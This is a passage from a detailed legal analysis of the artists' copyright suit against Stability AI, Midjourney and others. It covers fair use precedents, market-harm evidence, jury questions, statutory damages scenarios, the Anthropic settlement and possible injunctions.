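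ROSS lost even though its customers never saw the headnotes. The judges treated training as an intermediate step towards a rival product and called the use "minimally transformative at best", as quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026). The artists can use this reasoning, because if Orrick also judges training by what the finished product is for, he will be comparing their illustrations with generated ones.

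The Third Circuit distinguished the case from generative AI. ROSS's program created no new expression and only returned passages that judges had already written. Both sides in *Andersen* can use that distinction. The companies can argue that their use is transformative because their programs make new pictures. The artists can reply that ROSS lost even though its program produced nothing resembling a headnote, so fair use should be harder to establish for a program that does produce pictures. Maynard, Reichman and colleagues (2025) made a similar point about the trial court's earlier ruling, using AI-generated images as an example.

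Another difference is that ROSS competed with one identifiable product. *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) notes that it did so more directly than the companies in the big generative AI cases compete with the people suing them. But the trial judge thought headnotes less creative than the work of a novelist or artist, according to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use*, so the *Andersen* artists start from a better position on the second factor than Thomson Reuters did.

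Writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, Madigan (2026) welcomed the *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* decision in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. In *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, Authors Alliance (2026) called the decision a disservice to fair use.

### The Copyright Office's report

In May 2025, about six weeks before *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, the US Copyright Office released a pre-publication version of its report on generative AI training. The Office concluded that some training would be fair use and some would not. It said that training a general model on a large and varied collection will often be transformative, but that the claim is weaker when the model's output competes with the originals for the same audience.

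The Copyright Office accepted the dilution theory while admitting that this was "uncharted territory". It reasoned that thousands of AI-generated romance novels would probably reduce sales of the human-written ones used in training. It also rejected Stability AI's comparison of training to an art student's learning, saying that people keep imperfect impressions of what they see, while training involves perfect copies.

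Orrick does not have to follow the report, and the first two judges to rule after it disagreed about dilution. Chhabria's view was close to the Office's, while Alsup took the opposite view.

### Which decisions bind Judge Orrick

Only the Supreme Court and the Ninth Circuit can bind Orrick on federal copyright law. Alsup and Chhabria sat in the same district as he does, so their rulings are useful examples, but he does not have to follow them. He is also free to disagree with the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, although an appeals court's reasoning usually gets more attention than a trial judge's.

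That could change before the hearing in September 2027. ROSS intends to ask the Supreme Court to review its loss, according to PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence reportedly plans to ask the Supreme Court to review* (2026), but the Court refuses most such requests. The Ninth Circuit will not review *Bartz*'s fair use ruling because that case settled. Disputes in *Kadrey* were continuing in August 2026, when Williams's *AI Litigation Tracker* reported that the authors would soon question Mark Zuckerberg under oath.

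Two more rulings may come from Orrick's district. In *Concord v. Anthropic*, music publishers have asked Judge Eumi Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed the lyrics of 499 songs, by training its model Claude on them and in Claude's output, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). Anthropic says that the training was fair use and that users, not the company, cause any lyrics to appear (PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026)).

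The publishers say Claude displayed exact copies of their lyrics, which gives them an argument the book authors lacked. When Anthropic said it had no particular need for their lyrics, the publishers answered that a company with no need for a work has no good reason to copy it (PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026)). The *Andersen* artists could try the same argument if the companies say that no single picture mattered to the model.

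On 21 October, Lee seemed open to the idea that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. But on 30 October she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the kinds of output at issue (Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). Her view of mash-ups is the most relevant to image generators, because a new picture that blends artists' styles is more like a mash-up than a copied lyric.

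No decision on those motions had emerged by early December. On 4 November a judge dismissed claims over more than 20,000 songs but let the plaintiffs try again, as Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reported. That ruling apparently came in the publishers' separate second lawsuit.

In the other case, book authors are suing Databricks and MosaicML. MosaicML has admitted downloading Books3, the pirated collection. Judge Charles Breyer will hear both sides' motions for summary judgment on 18 December 2026, after moving the hearing from 30 October (PayAuthors' *Summary judgment hearing in the authors' Books3 suit against Databricks and MosaicML* (2026)). He could easily rule before the *Andersen* motions are due in June 2027.

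### Whether training is a new use of a picture

The Ninth Circuit decisions that most help the companies are about search engines. In *Kelly v. Arriba Soft* (2003), a search company had copied a photographer's pictures from the web and shown small versions in its results. The court ruled that this was fair use because the small pictures helped people find things and nobody would use them in place of the originals. It reached a similar result for Google's image search in *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2007). Orrick must follow both decisions, which show that a business may copy huge numbers of whole pictures from the web without permission.

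The artists can answer that a search engine sends people to the photographer's page. Midjourney's customers get a finished picture and have no reason to visit anyone's page. Under *Warhol*, that difference should matter a great deal.

The outcome on the first factor may differ between companies. Stable Diffusion grew out of university research, and Stability AI gave the model away as well as selling access to it. Midjourney sells subscriptions and circulated its list of artists' names. A company that advertises pictures in Greg Rutkowski's style will find it harder to argue that it copied art only to learn general facts about shapes and colours.

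I expect a judge to find training at least somewhat transformative for all the companies, since a model that can draw almost anything is much further from a painting than ROSS's product was from Westlaw. That would help the companies, but they could still lose on fair use. In *Kadrey*, Chhabria said that even a highly transformative use can infringe.

### Creative pictures, copied whole

The second factor favours the artists, because paintings and comics are at the centre of what copyright protects, but it rarely decides a case. In *Kelly*, the Ninth Circuit found that it favoured the photographer only slightly, partly because the pictures were already on the internet.

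The companies also copied essentially all of each picture, apart from the edges lost in cropping. In *Kelly*, the court accepted that a search engine had to copy entire images, which helps the companies. The judges in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* extended that reasoning to training, but both relied partly on the fact that the models would not reproduce any meaningful amount of the books.

That condition could be a problem for Stability AI and Runway. Stable Diffusion has memorised a small number of pictures, and people who download it can run it without any filter the companies might add. The free release therefore works against Stability AI on this factor, even though it makes the company look less commercial. Midjourney keeps its generator on its own computers, so it can block a prompt or check a picture before delivering it.

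### Artists' names in prompts and the market for commissions

The fourth fair use factor usually concerns people who buy the copy instead of the original. Gregory Manchess is more likely to lose new commissions to Midjourney than print sales, since few people would use it to avoid buying one of his existing prints. An art director who would have paid for a painting of an astronaut can type a description and get an image in a minute.

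Copyright gives Manchess no right to that commission, and another painter could take it by working in a similar style. For the loss to count against fair use, Orrick would have to accept market dilution or something close to it. The dilution argument is stronger for pictures than it was for the books in *Kadrey*, because a customer can replace a spot illustration with one generated image, while a generated novel is a substitute only if someone is willing to read it. Users also ask image generators for illustrators by name.

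Heikkilä's *This artist is dominating AI-generated art* (MIT Technology Review, 2022) reported that Rutkowski's name had appeared in about 93,000 prompts on Lexica, a site that then tracked more than 10 million Stable Diffusion images and prompts. That share, nearly one in a hundred, is striking evidence that users valued the association with his work, but it does not measure lost commissions. Many people added his name to make fantasy pictures look more polished and would never have hired a painter.

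Relying on Rutkowski is also a problem because the fourth fair use factor concerns the market for the works a company copied, and he was not among the artists with registered works. Brom or Manchess would need similar evidence of their own.

The companies will also say that each artist's pictures made up a tiny share of the training data, so leaving them out would have changed nothing. The Supreme Court partly answered this in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), when it told judges to consider what would happen if everyone did what the defendant did. By that measure, Orrick should consider the effect of companies generally training on illustrators' work, not the effect of removing Julia Kaye's comics from a collection of billions of images.

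### Licences for training pictures

A company that trains on pictures without paying may also deprive artists of licence fees. Judges Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count this loss. They thought the argument was circular, because a company owes a fee only if its use is not fair, which is what the judge has to decide.

The Third Circuit was more receptive. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) quotes it as finding that the market for licensing headnotes to train AI "is rapidly developing". Thomson Reuters had also used its headnotes to train its own search tool. ROSS's direct competition with Westlaw was so important to the result that Mills goes too far in reading the decision as a rule that training is not fair use wherever such a market exists or is emerging. *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (Skadden, 2025) explains that the trial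 judge had already counted a potential market for training data against ROSS in 2025.

The market for licensing pictures as training data is unusually well developed. OpenAI had licensed pictures from Shutterstock, a stock photo agency, before Stable Diffusion existed. In 2023 Adobe launched a generator that it said was trained on its own stock library and on openly licensed or public domain work. So the defendants can't easily claim that nobody sold pictures for training.

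Licensing fees are small, though. *Inside Big Tech's underground race to buy AI training data* (Paul and Tong, Reuters, 2024) reported that the image site Freepik had licensed most of its 200 million pictures at 2 to 4 cents each. At 4 cents, an artist with 1,000 pictures would have earned $40. Licensing all 2.32 billion English-captioned pictures in LAION-5B at these rates would have cost between $46 million and $93 million. Stability AI announced $101 million in funding in October 2022, so it could hardly have licensed them all, but it could have afforded a much smaller collection.

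Stock agencies can sell licences in bulk because they know who supplied each picture. LAION has no such records. This is a problem for the artists because their proposed class depends on finding the owners, and if that is hard to do, the companies can more easily say that licensing was impractical.

### Pictures from open web pages

Anthropic and Meta took books from pirate libraries. Judging by the allegations about LAION, the *Andersen* defendants mostly took pictures from public web pages, which should help their fair use defense.

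Alsup looked at each step separately. He held that training was fair use but that keeping pirated books in a permanent library for possible future use was not, partly because Anthropic could have bought them. Chhabria considered the downloading together with the training it was for. Under either approach, a company that copied a comic from Sarah Andersen's own website is in a better position than one that copied a stolen book, because she had put the comic there for people to see without paying.

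But she had not given anyone permission to copy it for a product. Some addresses in LAION also lead to reposts of an artist's work, or to shops selling prints and shower curtains that the artist may never have approved. The Copyright Office thought that *knowingly* training on pirated work should count against a developer. Automatically downloading billions of files does not show that a developer knew which ones were pirated, so the artists would need evidence of what the engineers knew.

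Storing the training data could become a separate issue. Stability AI still had the data in January 2026, and a judge who followed Alsup would ask why the company kept it. Part of the reason is that a company in a lawsuit has to preserve evidence. If employees also used the files for new projects, Stability AI would need to defend that use separately.

### What studies of artists' work have found

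Chhabria's ruling made it fairly clear that future plaintiffs need evidence that a generator's output reduces demand for their work. Economists have started to measure how generators affect artists in general.

The most relevant numbers come from *Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025), which analysed job posts on a large freelancing website from July 2021 to July 2023. After image generators came out, posts for work they can do, such as graphic design, fell by 17% relative to posts for jobs that are harder to automate.

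The comparison group makes this better evidence than a before-and-after count, because a general slump in hiring would affect both groups. It does not rule out every other cause, since demand for design work may have fallen faster than demand for other freelance jobs once the pandemic boom ended. The study also counts jobs advertised on one website rather than artists' earnings, and much of that work is logos and simple graphics.

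*The Short-Term Effects of Generative AI on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) followed freelancers on Upwork, another such website. After ChatGPT's release, those in the most exposed writing jobs got about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less. The researchers found similar effects from image generators. Freelancers with excellent records did no better than others, and the best may have done worse. That bears on Chhabria's suggestion in *Kadrey* that dilution might hurt famous authors less than unknown ones, though a top-rated freelancer on Upwork is not famous in the way that Andersen or Brom is.

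Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, come closest to testing whether a flood of AI-generated images displaces human work. They studied a large stock-image marketplace after it began to accept AI-generated pictures. The supply of pictures grew, buyers gained from the wider choice, and AI-generated work crowded out some of the human sellers. The effect is probably larger for stock pictures, which are easy to swap for one another, than for work like *Sarah's Scribbles*, whose readers have fewer alternatives.

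Surveys cover illustrators more directly but are less reliable. In a 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union, 26% of illustrators said they had already lost work to generative AI and 37% said it had reduced their income. Members chose whether to answer, and those who had lost work had more reason to. Illustrators also often can't know why a client stopped hiring them.

This evidence supports the claim that image generators reduce demand for some kinds of paid art, but it does not isolate the effect of copying without permission. The freelancing studies cover the arrival of image generators as a group, including OpenAI's DALL-E, which is not part of the case. If artists would have lost the same jobs to a generator trained only on licensed pictures, the companies can argue that the technology caused the loss, not the infringement. The artists' economist could test this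 by checking whether artists lost more work to generators that respond to artists' names than to generators that do not.

The studies provide even less evidence about the eight plaintiffs. A 17% fall in advertised design jobs does not show that Manchess lost a book cover commission, though his income records and Stability AI's customer list might. The law may not require such specific proof, because the fourth factor also covers potential markets. The Ninth Circuit also said in *Dr. Seuss Enterprises v. ComicMix* (2020) that the company claiming fair use has to bring evidence about market harm. But Meta had the same burden in *Kadrey*, and it still won when the authors suing it offered no evidence to counter its own.

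## What a jury would decide and what the companies could owe

If *Andersen* reaches trial, Judge Orrick will still decide whether the companies' copying was fair use. Jurors may have to settle disputed facts behind that decision, such as whether Gregory Manchess lost work because of an image generator, and they would decide how much an infringing company owes in statutory damages. The amount depends mainly on how many registered works are in the case. At the usual legal minimum of $750 per work, one company would owe $30,000 for 40 works and $150 million for 200,000.

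### Why the judge decides fair use

The rule comes from *Google v. Oracle*, the dispute over Java code in Android. A jury found Google's copying fair, but an appeals court overturned the verdict. Google argued that the appeals court should have accepted the verdict if substantial evidence supported it. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument in 2021, but decided for itself that the copying was fair.

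The Court treated fair use as a mixed question whose legal and factual parts judges should separate as far as they can. Factual questions can include whether copying harmed a market and how much of a work the defendant took, and appeals judges defer to a jury's answers to them. Whether those facts amount to fair use is mainly a legal question, because judges created the doctrine and their answers guide later cases.

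Google also relied on the Seventh Amendment, which preserves the right to a jury in many civil cases and limits judges' power to re-examine facts a jury has decided. The Court replied that whether a use is fair is ultimately a question of law, so the right to a jury does not include the right to have jurors resolve a fair use defence. Before the American Revolution, English judges had sometimes sent juries similar questions, such as whether a shortened book was a fair abridgment, but the Court thought these too different from modern fair use.

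The number of commissions Manchess lost to image generators is a question of fact in *Andersen*. It is a question of law whether commissions lost to pictures that copy nothing of his count as market harm, and Judges Alsup and Chhabria disagreed about it. If Orrick agrees with Alsup that they don't, nobody needs to count those commissions. If he agrees with Chhabria that they do, and the economists disagree about why Manchess lost work, he may need a jury's findings before he can rule.

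Orrick could give jurors a form with specific factual questions. That would be more useful than asking only whether the use was fair, because a yes or no answer would not show which facts the jury accepted.

### The questions left for jurors

At summary judgment, Orrick cannot choose between two credible experts, so a real disagreement over whether Stable Diffusion reproduces a painting would normally go to trial. But he can exclude an expert whose method is unreliable, which may leave one side without enough evidence to continue.

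| Question | What depends on it | How summary judgment could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company copy this registered work? | Training claims | The records prove it beyond real dispute, or the artists cannot trace the work |
| Does the model contain protected parts of the work? | Model and distribution theories, and part of the inducement claims | The artists have no adequate evidence about their own works |
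| Did the copying harm the work's market? | Fair use | The facts are undisputed, or Orrick rules that this kind of harm does not count |
| Did Midjourney's use of names or styles confuse consumers? | Lanham Act claims | The artists have too little evidence of likely confusion |
| Was the infringement wilful? | The maximum statutory award | The evidence could not support a finding of knowledge or recklessness |
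| How much does the company owe? | Every successful claim for damages | Orrick can exclude some works or kinds of damages, but jurors may still have to set the amount |

Copying for training is the factual question most likely to be resolved before trial. If an expert finds Manchess's painting in Stability AI's files and the company's records link it to a model, jurors will have little to decide about copying. Wilfulness is harder to resolve before trial because it depends on what people at the company knew and believed.

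Jurors may also have to decide whether Stability AI and Runway intended to encourage infringement. Midjourney is using the Supreme Court's decision in *Cox v. Sony* to try to narrow the film studios' suit against it. The studios answer that *Cox* still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*.

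A federal civil jury has at least six members, and its verdict must be unanimous unless both sides agree to accept a non-unanimous one. One unconvinced juror could therefore prevent a verdict on a claim.

### How the law values an infringed picture

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* (2025), a successful copyright owner can choose, at any time before final judgment, either statutory damages or actual damages plus the infringer's profits.

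Actual damages cover the artist's own loss, such as a licence fee the company should have paid. The artist can also claim the profits the company made from the infringement, except for any amount already counted in actual damages. To establish those profits, the artist has to prove only the company's gross revenue. The company must then prove its expenses and the part of its profit that came from other sources.

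Under that rule, an artist may receive very little for one picture. AI Magazine's *Top 10* (2026) put Midjourney's revenue at $500 million. If all of that were profit and came equally from the 5.85 billion pictures in LAION-5B, each would account for less than 9 cents. Artists whose names users typed into prompts could argue that their work contributed far more than average, but they would need evidence for a larger share.

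Statutory damages avoid this problem. They range from $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, or up to $150,000 if the artist proves the infringement was wilful. The minimum can fall to $200 if the company proves that it did not know, and had no reason to believe, that it was infringing. The usual minimum of $750 is 18,750 times the 4-cent licence fee that Freepik received for some of its pictures.

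The statute leaves the amount to "the court", but the Supreme Court held in *Feltner v. Columbia Pictures* (1998) that either side can insist on a jury. In that case, a judge had awarded $8.8 million for 440 television episodes. At the retrial, a jury awarded $31.68 million.

The award is per work, not per copy, so a company that used one painting to train five models would owe one award for it. The statute also treats all parts of a compilation as one work, so Sarah Andersen's 16 registered collections might produce only 16 awards, even though they contain many more comics. She could argue for more awards because the Ninth Circuit considers whether individual parts have economic value of their own.

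Companies that infringed the same painting separately can each owe an award for it. If they are jointly liable for the same infringement, they owe one award between them, and the artist can collect all of it from any one of them.

Only works registered in time qualify for statutory damages and legal fees. A House of Representatives report printed with the U.S. Code's *Sec. 412* says this rule also covers foreign works. A Polish painter can therefore sue over an unregistered painting but cannot collect statutory damages for it. An artist who registered too late can still seek an injunction, actual damages and profits.

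Wilfulness would be difficult to prove for the early models. An infringement is wilful if the company knew it was breaking the law or recklessly ignored the risk, so a reasonable, good-faith belief that training was fair use is a strong argument against wilfulness. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion before any American court had ruled on fair use for generative AI training, and two judges later found that training language models was fair use. Messages showing that its engineers thought they needed licences would weaken the company's argument.

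Copyright law's statutory damages do not apply to the Lanham Act claims. On those claims, the artists could seek compensation for their own losses and Midjourney's profits from using their names or imitating their styles. In the Ninth Circuit, the judge calculates those profits.

### Two calculations

No one can yet calculate the companies' real liability, because the number of works that will qualify is unknown. The examples below use the same formula for a small case and a large one:

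$$D = N \times A$$

Here $D$ is the total one company owes, $N$ is the number of infringed works, and $A$ is the award for each work. The calculations assume that:

- the company has lost on fair use and is liable for every work counted
- each work counts separately and has a timely registration
- the owners choose statutory damages
- the jury awards the same amount for every work
- legal fees and interest are left out

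The small scenario has 40 works belonging to the eight artists. The large one has a certified class with 200,000 works, about one for every 11,600 English-captioned pictures in LAION-5B. Both numbers are assumptions, not estimates of how many works will qualify.

| Award per work | 40 works | 200,000 works |
|---|---|---|
| $200, innocent infringement | $8,000 | $40 million |
| $750, ordinary minimum | $30,000 | $150 million |
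| $3,000, about the Anthropic settlement rate | $120,000 | $600 million |
| $30,000, ordinary maximum | $1.2 million | $6 billion |
| $150,000, wilful maximum | $6 million | $30 billion |

If Stability AI, Runway and Midjourney each separately infringed all 40 works, their combined liability would range from $90,000, the ordinary minimum, to $18 million, the maximum for wilful infringement.

The court in the Anthropic case called $750 the most common award in copyright cases. If a jury chose that amount here, the eight artists might win less than their experts cost. The judge can also order the losing side to pay the winner's legal fees. So the companies' financial risk depends much more on class certification than on what a jury decides about one painting.

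The highest totals for the class are unrealistic. In *Wakefield v. ViSalus* (2022), a case about automated phone calls, the Ninth Circuit held that total statutory damages can be so large that they violate due process, even when the amount for each violation is lawful. It sent a $925 million award back for the trial judge to reconsider. That decision binds Orrick, though it sets no fixed maximum.

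### What the Anthropic settlement suggests

The best-known class settlement in an AI copyright case is Anthropic's $1.5 billion agreement with book authors and publishers in *Bartz*. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case after Alsup retired, gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The agreement covers 482,460 works, which comes to about $3,100 per work before fees and costs.

Each owner's payment also depends on the lawyers' fees and the number of claims. The authors' lawyers asked for $187.5 million, but the judge allowed about $101.6 million, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports claims for 440,490 works, or 91.3% of the list. If the remaining money were split equally among those works, the payment would be about $3,175 per work before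 other costs.

Such a high claim rate would be hard to match in *Andersen*. The *Bartz* administrator had a list of books and contact details from more than 170 publishers, and reached owners of 99.5% of the works. LAION's web addresses offer no comparable way to reach illustrators. Anthropic gets no money back if owners do not file claims, so fewer claims would have meant a larger payment for each claimant.

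The $3,000 figure is a useful comparison but a poor prediction for *Andersen*. Anthropic paid to settle claims about pirated books after Alsup had ruled that training on books was fair use. The artists' main claim is about training itself, so the companies may owe nothing for it if the artists lose on fair use. If the artists win, they will have overcome a defence that succeeded in *Bartz*, which could justify asking for more.

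The settlement released Anthropic only from claims about past copying of the listed books, not from claims about future conduct or Claude's output. Midjourney and Stability AI would presumably want a settlement to cover pictures their generators have already made, and the artists could ask to be paid for giving up those claims.

Some authors objected that $1.5 billion was far less than the maximum of $150,000 per work would yield. According to the Authors Guild, Martínez-Olguín answered that winning billions at trial could itself have put the authors' money at risk, partly because of due process limits. A smaller defendant might also be unable to pay a judgment.

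### What the companies could afford

Anthropic was able to spread its payments over nearly two years. It paid $300 million in October 2025, and the last of four instalments is due in September 2027, according to Silicon Canals. The *Andersen* defendants are much smaller, and none publishes full accounts showing how much cash it has available.

Stability AI (2026) announced $76 million in new funding in August, bringing its total since June 2024 to $232 million. At the ordinary minimum, a class of 200,000 works would cost the company almost twice the new funding and nearly two-thirds of the total. It has presumably spent some of that money, so paying would probably be harder than this comparison suggests.

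Midjourney looks better able to pay. The $500 million revenue figure comes from a trade magazine, not audited accounts, but other reports also describe a profitable business. Clark reported in *Discord's Midjourney Deal Could Supercharge Its Revenue* that the company had made hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue without venture capital. In March 2026, The Information described Midjourney as profitable but said it might have to accept outside investment as competition grew. On those figures, Midjourney might survive a $150 million judgment, but a $600 million judgment would exceed a year's revenue.

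Less is publicly known about Runway and DeviantArt. Runway announced $308 million in new funding in April 2025, but that does not show how much money it has left. Wix, a website-building company, bought DeviantArt for $36 million in 2017. A parent company does not normally have to pay a subsidiary's debts, so Wix's resources may not be available to the artists.

Stability AI also faces suits from EVOX and Getty, and Midjourney faces the studios' claims. If each of the roughly 104,000 photographs that PayAuthors reports in EVOX's suit qualified for a separate minimum award, Stability AI alone could owe $78 million, slightly more than its latest funding. The artists may therefore get more from an early settlement than from a larger judgment after other creditors have collected.

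### Orders to stop or destroy a model

Orrick, not the jury, would decide whether to grant an injunction. Federal law lets a court issue one on reasonable terms to prevent infringement, and it applies nationwide. Winning the case would not automatically entitle the artists to an injunction. Under *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a Supreme Court patent decision whose test courts also apply to copyright, they would have to show that they face lasting harm that money cannot repair, and that an injunction would be fair to both sides and would not harm the public interest.

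An order could be much narrower than a shutdown. Orrick could bar a company from using the artists' pictures in future training, require it to block certain outputs, or stop it from distributing a particular model. If Midjourney lost only on the claims over names, an order could cover its lists and advertising without affecting the generator's weights.

In its final judgment, the court can also order the "destruction or other reasonable disposition" of infringing copies. For the training claim, that most clearly means the downloaded pictures. The statute also covers masters, film negatives and "other articles by means of which such copies or phonorecords may be reproduced". A model could be covered if it contains a copy of an artist's picture, or if someone can use it to reproduce one.

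The artists will have a weaker argument for destroying a model if they prove only that the company copied pictures to train it, because the statute does not plainly cover everything made with the help of an infringing copy. Evidence that the model memorised pictures would therefore matter for this remedy, even if the artists could win damages without it.

Orrick would still not have to order a model destroyed. A congressional report printed with the statute explains that the flexible wording lets courts avoid "needless waste". He might instead order a company to remove a memorised picture or retrain the model, especially if the artists' works make up a tiny part of what the model contains. The *Bartz* settlement required Anthropic to destroy its pirated book files, subject to its duty to preserve evidence, but did not require it to destroy its models.

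Even a destruction order would have limited effect on Stable Diffusion. People have downloaded the model more than 350 million times, according to The Next Web's *Stability AI raises $76mn from Universal, Warner, Sony Music and EA*. Orrick could order Stability AI and Runway to delete their copies and stop supplying more, but he could not recover the copies people have already downloaded. Midjourney keeps its models on computers it controls, so an order against it could be much more effective.

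### What could happen after the September 2027 hearing

The companies could win most or all of the copyright case without a trial if Orrick finds that training was fair use and the artists cannot prove that the models contain their works. A fair use ruling limited to training would not automatically protect a company that distributes a model containing copies. Midjourney would also need to defeat the Lanham Act claims. The artists could appeal a judgment for the companies.

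**A partial ruling followed by a trial** looks more likely than a complete win for either side, because the claims depend on different evidence. Orrick could reject the model theory but leave a dispute about training for jurors. Or he could rule that a company infringed and let the jury decide only wilfulness and damages. In *Bartz*, Alsup found that training was fair use but left the piracy claims for trial.

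A final ruling may come long after a partial one. Chhabria ruled on Meta's training in June 2025, but Chat GPT Is Eating the World lists the next summary judgment hearing in that case, on claims about sharing pirated books, for 25 February 2027, which is 20 months later. Those claims could still go to trial after that.

The two sides could settle before or after the hearing. In January 2026, they were still discussing a plan for mediation or another way to settle, according to the *Joint Case Management Statement*. A private deal with the eight artists would leave other artists free to sue. A class settlement could bind many more people, but Orrick would have to approve it after class members received notice and a chance to object.

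Stability AI has less cash to offer than Anthropic, but it could also offer licences, limits on future training or a way for artists to remove their work. Its recent partnerships with record companies make a licensing deal more plausible, although each of those companies can negotiate for a large catalogue at once, and illustrators have no comparable organisation in this case. A settlement would leave the legal questions unanswered, as The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement* noted of *Bartz*.

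Apart from an appeal over class certification, Judge Orrick could ask the Ninth Circuit to consider an important and disputed legal question before trial if an answer might shorten the case. The Ninth Circuit would have to agree to hear it. *ROSS* reached the Third Circuit this way, so a fair use question can qualify.

Anthropic also sought early review of Alsup's rulings on fair use and class certification. Alsup refused to pause the case, partly because a trial would give the appeals court a fuller record, as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Denied Bid to Delay Groundbreaking AI Copyright Trial* reported. Orrick might also want a fuller record if the parties still disagree about what Stable Diffusion contains. If he sends a question to the Ninth Circuit, the wait could be long, as it has been in the GitHub Copilot appeal.
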